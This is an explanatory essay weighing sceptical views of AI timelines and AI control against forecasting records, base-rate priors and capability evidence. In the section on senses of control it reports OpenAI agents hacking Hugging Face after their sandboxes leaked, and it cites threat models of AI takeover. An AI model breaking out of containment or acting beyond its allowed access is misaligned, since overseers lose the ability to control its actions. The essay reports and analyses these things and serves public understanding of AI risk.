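# Sceptical views on AI timelines and AI control, and the evidence

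## What is being forecast and what control means

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Some well-informed people think powerful AI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, is decades away or will never come. Others, and sometimes the same people, think it will stay under human control, as earlier technologies have. Public debate tends to treat these two opinions as one, but they rest on different premises, so evidence against one may not be evidence against the other.

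The dispute intensified in November 2026, when a mathematician at Anthropic worked with the company's AI model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. His former colleague Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, replied that an AI that still cannot drive is an odd sort of superintelligence, according to Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*. Waymo's robotaxis do drive themselves, but they use a system built only for driving, so LeCun's objection applies only to general-purpose models. Nobody can judge either man's claim without first defining "superintelligence".

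### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most common milestone, but its definition is the least settled. It usually means AI that matches or beats skilled people across nearly all non-physical work. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cites a more demanding version, a single system that can perform every economically valuable task. It also cites a much weaker milestone from the forecasting site Metaculus, "human-machine intelligence parity", which was judged by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave this a 95% chance of happening by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor found the figure unsurprising and of little use, since exam results are a poor guide to whether a system can do a job.

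In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with a Google executive, LeCun objects to the word "general" in AGI (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He argues that people are specialists, since a $30 gadget can beat them at chess. He says people use "AGI" to mean human-level AI, which has all the capabilities of people and perhaps exceeds them in some domains. He prefers to call advanced intelligence "artificial super intelligence", because that term assumes nothing about the nature of human intelligence.

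Surveys of AI researchers ask about human-level machine intelligence, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also ask about the full automation of labour, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not employers have replaced any workers. Since an occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, the two dates should be close together unless jobs contain work that nobody would write down as a task. Narayanan, in a September 2026 note, expects that they do. He thinks AI will take over whatever people understand well enough to specify, and people will keep the hard-to-formalise work in between.

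Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition depends on effects, so a system well short of AGI could qualify if it were used widely enough, and a highly capable system would not if nobody deployed it.

A superhuman AI researcher is a system that does the job of the best human AI researchers, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Forecasters single it out because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined this leading to "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", which could then design even better machines (quoted in Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The current word is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people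 at virtually every intellectual task. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual concept is incoherent. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are themselves working with AI, so asking them when superintelligence will arrive would miss their position.

A forecaster can date these milestones decades apart without contradicting herself. She might expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2032 but the full automation of labour only in 2075, because much AI research happens on computers, where a system can try an idea thousands of times and check the result. Nursing and plumbing need robots, and practice on patients or pipes is slow and can do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar contrast between the game-playing program AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself for a few hours, and self-driving cars. The cars improved through a similar loop of practice,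 but it took over two decades because safety limited how much further each round could go than the last. The forecaster's date for transformative AI might fall anywhere between her other two, depending on how much of the economy she thinks has to change.

The gap between her dates also reflects her view of self-improvement. Someone who expects an automated researcher to produce superintelligence within months, and superintelligence to solve robotics soon after, will date nearly all the milestones within a few years of each other.

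### When a capability exists and when it changes the economy

Even a precisely defined milestone does not determine when daily life will change. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: the invention of an AI method, the development of products that use it, the decision by a person or company to adopt a product, and diffusion, the wider spread of use through society. They argue that this sequence takes decades.

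In software, for example, Narayanan observed that by September 2026 AI was writing close to all of the code at many companies. Those companies shipped products moderately faster, but he thought it was still unclear whether users were better off. A forecaster who had predicted that AI would write this much code would have been right, but would have been wrong to infer that software engineers would be obsolete. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, quotes the AI researcher François Chollet making a similar distinction between tasks and jobs. Chollet said that AI could not yet perform any job that existed in 2022 from end to end, not even a translator's.

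### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast spreads probability over years. Its median is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone will have arrived. The other half of the probability covers later years and "never". The median of a panel is the middle answer, and its members can still disagree widely.

Two forecasters can give the same median date for AGI but very different odds of its arriving early or late. Suppose both give 2045 as their median. The first puts a 10% chance on AGI arriving before 2040 and a 10% chance on its arriving after 2050. The second puts 10% on its arriving before 2029 and 30% on its not arriving this century. A government deciding what to prepare for by 2029 has much more to worry about if the second forecaster is right, but that forecaster also gives far more credence to the sceptical view that AGI won't arrive in a lifetime.

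Published probabilities also need careful reading. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028. Clark's median is therefore no later than 2028, but he leaves a 40% chance that it happens later or never. If it still has not happened in 2029, that alone would not show that he had been unreasonable, though a long run of such misses would.

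Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a shorter-range forecast in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. Christiano did not propose a constant yearly rate, but if the same chance held every year, the probability of superintelligence within *n* years would be 1 − (2/3)^*n*, which passes one half after about 20 months.

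Forecasters also change their minds, so a median forecast is hard to use without its date. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) reminded readers that his group, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had promised to update its forecasts in both directions.

### Three senses of control

In its plainest sense, control means that an operator can stop, correct or replace a system. The engineering tools for this that Narayanan and Kapoor list include monitoring, circuit breakers that halt operations when a reading passes a safety threshold, and the rule of "least privilege", under which a system gets access only to what its task requires. They regard human approval of every action as an extreme form of oversight that in most settings either becomes rubber-stamping or loses out to less careful competitors. An AI takeover, as Christiano defines it, would be the failure of this kind of control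 on the largest scale. In a lecture that Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*, he said that AI systems would be in charge, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military.

Control can also mean that developers can shape a system's aims. This is the problem of alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. LeCun wants systems that are "controllable and safe by design", a phrase from a Paris talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*. He contrasts this approach with fine-tuning, the further training developers use to adjust language models' behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more from limits outside the system than from alignment.

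Control can also mean society's control, through laws, licences, liability and public pressure, over who builds AI and what they may do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Cruise, a self-driving car company that put cars on the road more aggressively than Waymo. Cruise had a worse safety record, and it fell behind largely because it lost its licence.

A system can be under control in one of these senses and out of control in another. A model that obeys a fraudster does what its user intends and stops when told to, which leaves the law to deal with the fraudster. A model with bad aims may do little damage while its operators can still switch it off. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, an interview with Forlini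 (2026), LeCun said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to hold them, leaked. On his account, OpenAI failed only at containment. Anyone who thinks the agents were pursuing something nobody had asked for will also see a failure of alignment.

### Who holds which pair of views

LeCun is the best-known proponent of the view that human-level AI is far off and will be controllable. He has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, but he thinks models trained on text will not. He said in April 2026 that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). While at Meta, he had said that human-level AI was at least a decade away (Digital Watch, *Human-level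 AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns*). Both statements are lower bounds, so they rule out the next few years but are consistent with either 2040 or 2080.

LeCun's confidence about control rests partly on this distance. 박 (2026) reported in October, in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, that LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction, arguing that present AI is not smart enough and that progress is too gradual for a superhuman system to appear suddenly. Some of his confidence would remain even if advanced AI arrived sooner than he expects. He told Manyika that "we will still be their boss" even if AI systems become better than people at scientific research.

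Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change and continued human control, and their view does not depend on AI capabilities growing slowly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that risks arise when people deploy AI, which leaves many points at which to intervene, and that this would hold even if AI began to improve itself. Narayanan was more guarded in his September 2026 note. He wrote that human bottlenecks keep people in control, but that this balance could break under "full RSI", a closed loop of self-improvement without people in it, and he recommended targeting such loops for regulation. The pair's optimism also depends on how capable AI becomes, regardless of when. They call control "much more tractable" if AI never becomes meaningfully more capable than people working with AI.

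Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University and a long-standing critic of language models, doubts that AGI is close but still worries about AI. In December 2026 he said that AGI would not arrive in 2027 and called for global regulation modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, according to Haberler's *New York Üniversitesi profesörü Gary Marcus, 2027'de AGI'ye ulaşılamayacağını söyledi* (2026). Many people with short timelines would accept that forecast, since it rules out only one year. Marcus (2026) argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks, but that fearing extinction by 2030 is absurd. He worries mostly about whether society can control AI, a concern that weak, unreliable systems can justify as well as strong ones.

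Christiano thinks powerful AI may be near and would be hard to control. He put the risk of a takeover within a year closer to 10% than 1%, and he gives no single current approach more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope disagree with him about control, but not necessarily about dates. Their essay *AI is easy to control* appeared in late 2023. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023), a reply from a more pessimistic researcher, reports that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. Their main reason is that developers can inspect and directly alter the inside of an AI system, which nobody can do to a person. If that argument is right, it applies to a system built in 2027 as well as to one built in 2060. The argument is three years old and predates the agents of 2026.

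### Denying what AI can do and doubting what follows

Timeline sceptics can doubt the predicted direction of change or its speed and scale, a distinction the philosopher Dan Williams draws in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He starts from three predictions that he calls the superintelligence perspective: within a few years AI will automate most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each prediction combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale.

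The sceptics Williams calls "responsible" accept that AI capabilities are growing fast, and they assume no mysterious ingredient in human thought that machines could never replicate. But they think self-improvement may go more slowly than those who predict it expect, superintelligence may turn out uneven and less powerful, and society may change gradually. Williams contrasts this view with calling today's systems fancy auto-complete, and with confident predictions that deep learning is about to "hit a wall", a phrase from the title of a 2022 essay by Marcus.

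Some sceptics do not fit neatly on one side of the line. LeCun told his audience at Brown that "AI sucks" and that its command of language fools people into thinking it is smart, which is close to denial. By October, he was saying in Seoul that AI merely replays accumulated human knowledge except in mathematics and software development, which is a large exception. Williams counts Narayanan among the responsible sceptics, and most of what Narayanan and Kapoor argue does concern speed. But they also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Those predictions are about what AI can do, so experiments can refute them even if the economy changes slowly.

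Williams leans towards the sceptics, but says he knows of no conclusive argument for their side. He says sceptics must therefore allow that the people he affectionately calls crazy might be right, and he thinks this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

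## The argument from past predictions and base rates

One sceptical argument requires no knowledge of how AI works. AI researchers have promised human-level machines since the 1950s and have repeatedly missed their own deadlines, and vast, sudden changes in how people live are very rare. The argument concludes that forecasts of powerful AI within a few years deserve little weight, however clever the reasoning behind them. As Williams puts it, "Crazy things rarely happen." The people he calls crazy are predicting the largest and fastest transformation in human history.

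### The record of early dates

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they still could not. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council and reported that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He put much of the blame on "combinatorial explosion": the number of possibilities a program has to search grows so quickly with the size of a problem that methods that work on toy examples fail on real ones. Support for AI research in British universities fell sharply afterwards.

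Anyone can assemble a list of bad predictions by looking for them, though. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) instead used a database of 257 predictions about AI. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had collected them by searching the literature from 1950 onward. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI.

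Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint if a predictor gave a range, and the stated year if a predictor gave a year with a 50% chance. When someone had predicted only a partial AI, or a superintelligent one, he left the date unchanged because the two kinds were about equally common. Some phrases required a judgement call. For example, "within thirty years" puts AI fifteen years away if read as a range, or thirty if read as an end date.

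The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Predictions most often placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, a range that included 21 of the 62 predictions Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert and 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be checked fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which is evidence against the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

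The most damaging result in Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' predictions looked just like amateurs', rested on a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) reported, with Armstrong and Sotala's agreement, that they had misread their own spreadsheet. The column they used to separate experts from amateurs recorded the method behind each prediction, and "expert authority" was one of the methods. As a result, several people, including I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and amateurs.

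AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the blog version of Grace's correction, includes a new breakdown by Armstrong. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. The data are very sparse, but the groups seem to differ, and the people who had chosen to work on AGI were the most optimistic.

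AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* says published dates lean early partly because optimists are more likely to enter the field, and partly because optimistic predictions are more likely to get published. Less prominent researchers were more cautious than Simon. When the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

Until AGI exists, the only forecasts of its date that we can show to be wrong are those that were too early. A 1990 forecast that AGI would arrive in 2150 may turn out to be further off than Simon's, but we can't yet show that it is wrong. So all the known errors would be predictions that were too early, even if forecasters' errors were scattered evenly around the true date.

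Armstrong and Sotala's more general conclusion still holds despite the spreadsheet error. Experts tend to judge well when they get quick feedback on earlier judgements, and people who predict when AGI will arrive get almost none. AGI may also depend on new insights, and it is much harder to predict when an insight will come than how long hard work will take. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs insight, and noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when such problems will be solved. They advised people to be far more uncertain about any AI timeline. That advice applies equally to confident forecasts that AGI will arrive in 2028 and to confident forecasts that it will not arrive before 2080.

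### Putting a number on "rarely"

One way to estimate the chance of AGI in the next decade is to look only at base rates, the frequencies with which comparable things have happened. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into AI research and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

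He starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The rule starts with every value of that chance between 0 and 1 being equally likely, so the estimate before the first trial is their average, 1/2. Each failure lowers the estimate, and after *T* failures it is 1/(*T* + 2).

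Davidson lets the forecaster replace the starting value of 1/2 with something more sensible. Call it *f*, the chance of success assumed for the first year of effort. With the setting he prefers for how much each failure counts, the estimate for the next year after *T* failures is 1/(*T* + 1/*f*). To find the chance of success at some point in the next *n* years, multiply together the chances of failing in each of those years and subtract the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves:

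chance of arrival within *n* years = *n* / (*T* + *n* − 1 + 1/*f*)

Counting from 1956, the field has gone 70 years without AGI. Laplace's *f* of 1/2 gives a 10/81 chance of AGI in the next ten years, or about 12%. Davidson's central choice of 1/300 gives 10/379, or about 2.6%.

The table shows the results of the same formula for other values of *f* and other starting dates that Davidson considered. These dates include around 2000, by which time computing power comparable to the brain's had become affordable, and around 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols.

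| Assumed chance in the first year (*f*) | Counting from 2000 | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 27% | 12% | 2.6% |
| 1/100 | 7.4% | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| 1/300 | 3.0% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% |

The answer depends largely on the choice of *f*, because the formula adds 1/*f* to the years of failure. If *f* is 1/2, this adds only 2, so the starting date matters a great deal. If *f* is 1/300, this adds 300, so it makes little difference whether the field has been failing for 26 years or 70.

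Laplace's value is much too high. It implies that the researchers at Dartmouth should have given themselves an even chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. To find a better value, Davidson looked at several classes of comparable events. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years, and then allowed for having listed only successes. That gave him a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. He got an upper limit of about 1/130 by counting two past developments that transformed work and society as much as AGI might. Notable mathematical conjectures had been resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. He considered all these arguments fairly weak, and thought a reasonable person's estimates could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

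Someone who picks 1/300 is assuming that, before anyone had tried, AGI had only an even chance of arriving within about 300 years. The failures since 1956 then lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. The low number therefore comes almost entirely from the initial assumption that AGI would be extremely hard, and very little from the long history of disappointment that sceptics often treat as their best evidence.

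Counting calendar years also treats 1960 and 2026 alike, although AI research now uses far more people and computing power. Davidson therefore tried counting effort. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that in one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work researchers have put in. In another, it is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. Both quantities were growing quickly, so the coming years contained many more trials. In 2021, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years, 8% with researchers' time and 15% with computing power. After combining these methods and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he settled on 8% by 2036 (with a plausible range of 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100.

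The isolated person still knows nothing about how close the field has come, so a year that produces a much better AI system counts as a failure to reach AGI, just as 1957 does. Davidson acknowledged this, and thought in 2021 that it made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By 2026 the omission may make them too low.

A base rate can mislead badly once conditions change, as an example from mathematics shows. At the start of 2026, six of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems were still open. If each had a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any year, independently of the others, the chance of two or more being solved in 2026 was about 1 in 2,000. Two were solved, as Williams notes, and AI played a central part in both solutions. The historical rate came from mathematicians working without AI.

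Davidson meant his figures as a prior, to be revised as other evidence comes in. To reach 50%, a sceptic who starts at 2.6% would need evidence about 37 times more likely if AGI is less than ten years away than if it is further off. Evidence ten times more likely would take her to about 21%. This calculation makes the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence more precise, but she still has to judge how strong the evidence from recent progress is. If she shares LeCun's view that models trained on text will never reach human level, she might expect much the same progress in language models whether AGI is near or far off, so seeing that progress would hardly change her estimate.

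### Forecasts that were too slow

People who expect powerful AI soon have a reply to the history of failed promises: the recent errors have mostly run the other way. Their best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on AI and other global risks and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 questions to resolve. On four of the AI questions, this is how likely the two groups had thought the actual outcome:

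| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

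The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The forecasters also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as machines actually did. So the misses on AI probably reflect a belief about AI in particular rather than general pessimism about technology. The four AI misses are also less independent than they look in separate rows, since anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to miss all four.

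Across all the resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. This is some evidence against expecting judgement alone to predict better than the trend, whether the forecaster is a sceptic or not.

Ajeya Cotra follows AI closely, yet she quickly came to think her forecast for 2026 was too cautious. She now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the system completes about half the time. In January 2026 the longest time horizon of any system was 4 hours 49 minutes. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. The existing trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours.

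In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, but only four of them reliably. On 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast of 24 hours already felt much too conservative, and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours by December. No measurement had yet passed 24 hours, but she now expected more progress in the remaining ten months.

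A year earlier she had made the opposite mistake, with forecasts for 2025 that were too high on almost every benchmark. But her revenue forecast was far too low. She expected the main AI companies to be earning about $17 billion a year by December, but the figure was about $30.5 billion. She suspects this was partly because her baseline, an estimate of their 2024 revenue, was too low.

### Forecasts that were too fast

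AI progress has so far been slower than predicted by *AI 2027*, the best-known detailed forecast of the period. Published in April 2025, it describes AI taking over all programming early in 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. It contains many measurable predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a self-assessment published in February, found that progress on these was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. A note added in July put it at about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures included and how they were combined.

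The results were mixed. The scenario predicted that AI systems would solve 85% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the prediction. Some of the predictions for mid-2026 were wrong. As far as the three could tell, the Chinese government has not merged the country's AI projects into one.

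The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the result depends on the method they used. Even so, the error is modest. Progress that was predicted to take a year takes about 18 months at 65% of the predicted pace, and 16 months at 75%. Simon's twenty-year prediction, by contrast, is still unfulfilled after more than sixty years. This comparison somewhat favours *AI 2027*, because the grades cover only the early steps of its scenario. It is too early to grade its most dramatic claims, which are about what happens once AI can do AI research.

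Its authors were never confident about 2027 either. Several newspapers reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the end of humanity. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* responds to those reports. It lists his and Lifland's past medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row of the table applies the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo reported in April.

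| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In 2025 Lifland moved his forecast to later dates, partly because he and his colleagues had corrected errors in their model. In autumn 2025 Kokotajlo said events were going somewhat slower than the scenario. In April 2026 both moved their forecasts earlier again, mainly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an AI system would need to replace a company's programmers, from three years to one. He based this change on his judgement of Claude Opus 4.6, which had impressed him, rather than on a measurement.

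Other forecasters also shortened their timelines in 2026. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an analyst at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research raised their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress.

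Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts don't fit the sceptics' joke that AGI is always twenty years away, because the wait they predict has shrunk over the longer run. Kokotajlo's forecast put AGI about eight years away in 2021 and about three years away in April 2026, while Lifland's went from nearly forty years away to about seven. During 2025, however, Kokotajlo's median date slipped by more than three years, when the joke would imply a slip of about one. A median that can move that much in twelve months is a poor basis for confidence about any particular year.

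Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance of happening. If the prediction fails, that will count against Anthropic's forecasting, but it will be very weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive in 2029 or 2060.

### What benchmark forecasts say about AGI

Benchmarks are popular with forecasters because they produce a score by a known date. There is no known date for resolving forecasts about AGI, and skill at predicting benchmark scores may not carry over to predicting AGI. In the 2022 tournament, participants who did well on the early questions held no distinctive view of the long-run risks. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-run judgements to trust.

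Individual successes are also hard to interpret. Williams cites a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026, which has held up surprisingly well. Five years is a long time in this field, so the scenario deserves some credit. But many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and we remember the ones who were right. The tournament is better evidence about forecasters in general because its organisers chose the participants before anyone knew the answers.

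Recent surprises about real-world use of AI don't obviously favour sceptics who distrust benchmarks, though these sceptics often say that real-world use is the better test. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that participants in a survey forecasting AI progress in 2025 expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. The same participants underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Unlike a benchmark score, revenue shows that customers are willing to pay, but it doesn't show how much more work they get done or whether AI can do whole jobs.

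How much the 2022 misses should worry a sceptic depends on why she expected AGI to be far off. The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. A sceptic who gave 1% because she thought AI was decades from olympiad mathematics was wrong about that and should raise her estimate, perhaps by a lot. The misses don't yet weaken the case of someone who chose 1% because she thought a machine could win the gold medal and still be unable to learn an ordinary job, since her case depends on what current systems lack, which no forecasting record can settle.

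## The argument that current methods cannot reach general intelligence

People who make this argument usually name an ability that current systems lack and that they think more data and computing power will not supply. Most respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. But the critics disagree about what is missing, and the results of 2026 have weakened some of their arguments much more than others.

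### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Training favours anything that improves the predictions, including grammar, facts and some grasp of what the text describes.

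Developers call this stage pretraining. Afterwards they train the model on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers. Since about 2024 the leading companies have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning. The model writes out long chains of reasoning about problems in mathematics or programming, software checks the results, and training makes the model more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that worked. The developers then normally freeze the weights, so conversations with customers do not change the network. A model in use can still take account of anything in its context, meaning the text and images it has been given.

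### Predicting symbols and understanding the world

LeCun's main objection is to pretraining on text. A network can assign a probability to every possible next token, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If a network has to predict a single frame, it tends to produce a blurred average of the possibilities. LeCun concludes that the method behind language models doesn't work for predicting the physical world. He also thinks text contains too little information about that world to teach a machine how objects behave. He prefers networks that predict an abstract summary of what comes next and leave out details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

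He often supports this by comparing amounts of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, the child has taken in 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 bytes, or roughly 10^14. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next and people who are blind from birth still develop normal intelligence.

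Experimental evidence is mixed on whether predicting symbols can produce a model of the world. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to match. So a network can learn something about what the symbols represent, at least when they represent something as simple as a game on a small board.

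In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed the limits of what a network had learned from directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Its own directions were almost always valid, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from them contained streets that don't exist. When they closed 1% of the streets, so that the network had to handle detours, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

### Whether errors compound

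In talks from 2023 onwards, LeCun added an argument about length. Suppose each step of an answer has a probability *e* of going wrong, independently of the other steps, and that one wrong step ruins the answer. The chance of getting through *n* steps is then:

(1 − *e*)^*n*

With an error rate of 1% per step, a run of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a run of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, a run of 1,000 steps succeeds 37% of the time, but a run of 10,000 steps almost always fails. On these assumptions, making a system ten times more accurate only lets it work for about ten times as long.

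The algebra is correct, but it leaves out what a system does after a mistake. Suppose that a system that has gone wrong notices and repairs the problem with probability *r* at each later step. The outcome of a step now depends on what happened earlier, so multiplying the separate probabilities no longer gives the chance of success. The chance that the system is on track after *n* steps becomes:

*r* / (*e* + *r*) + [*e* / (*e* + *r*)] × (1 − *e* − *r*)^*n*

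If *r* is zero, this reduces to LeCun's formula. If *r* is above zero, the second term approaches zero as the run gets longer, and the chance approaches *r* / (*e* + *r*). With an error rate of 1% and a repair rate of 20%, the chance is about 95% after either a thousand steps or a million.

Models trained to reason check their work, abandon approaches that fail and test the programs they write. Reinforcement learning encourages this, because a run that recovers from a mistake can still reach the right answer and be rewarded. LeCun's formula remains a fair guide where nobody can detect or undo a mistake. For example, an agent that deletes a customer's only copy of a file can't restore it, even if it notices the mistake ten steps later. The formula is a good reason to worry about work of this kind, but it doesn't show that long tasks in general are out of reach.

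### Generalising beyond the training data

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases close to their training data and fail unpredictably on others. In an experiment published in 1998, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but gave it only even numbers, which all end in 0. The network never learned to produce a final 1, so it copied odd numbers wrongly. A person would probably have seen that the rule was to copy whatever came in. Marcus concluded that AI needs explicit symbols and rules alongside neural networks.

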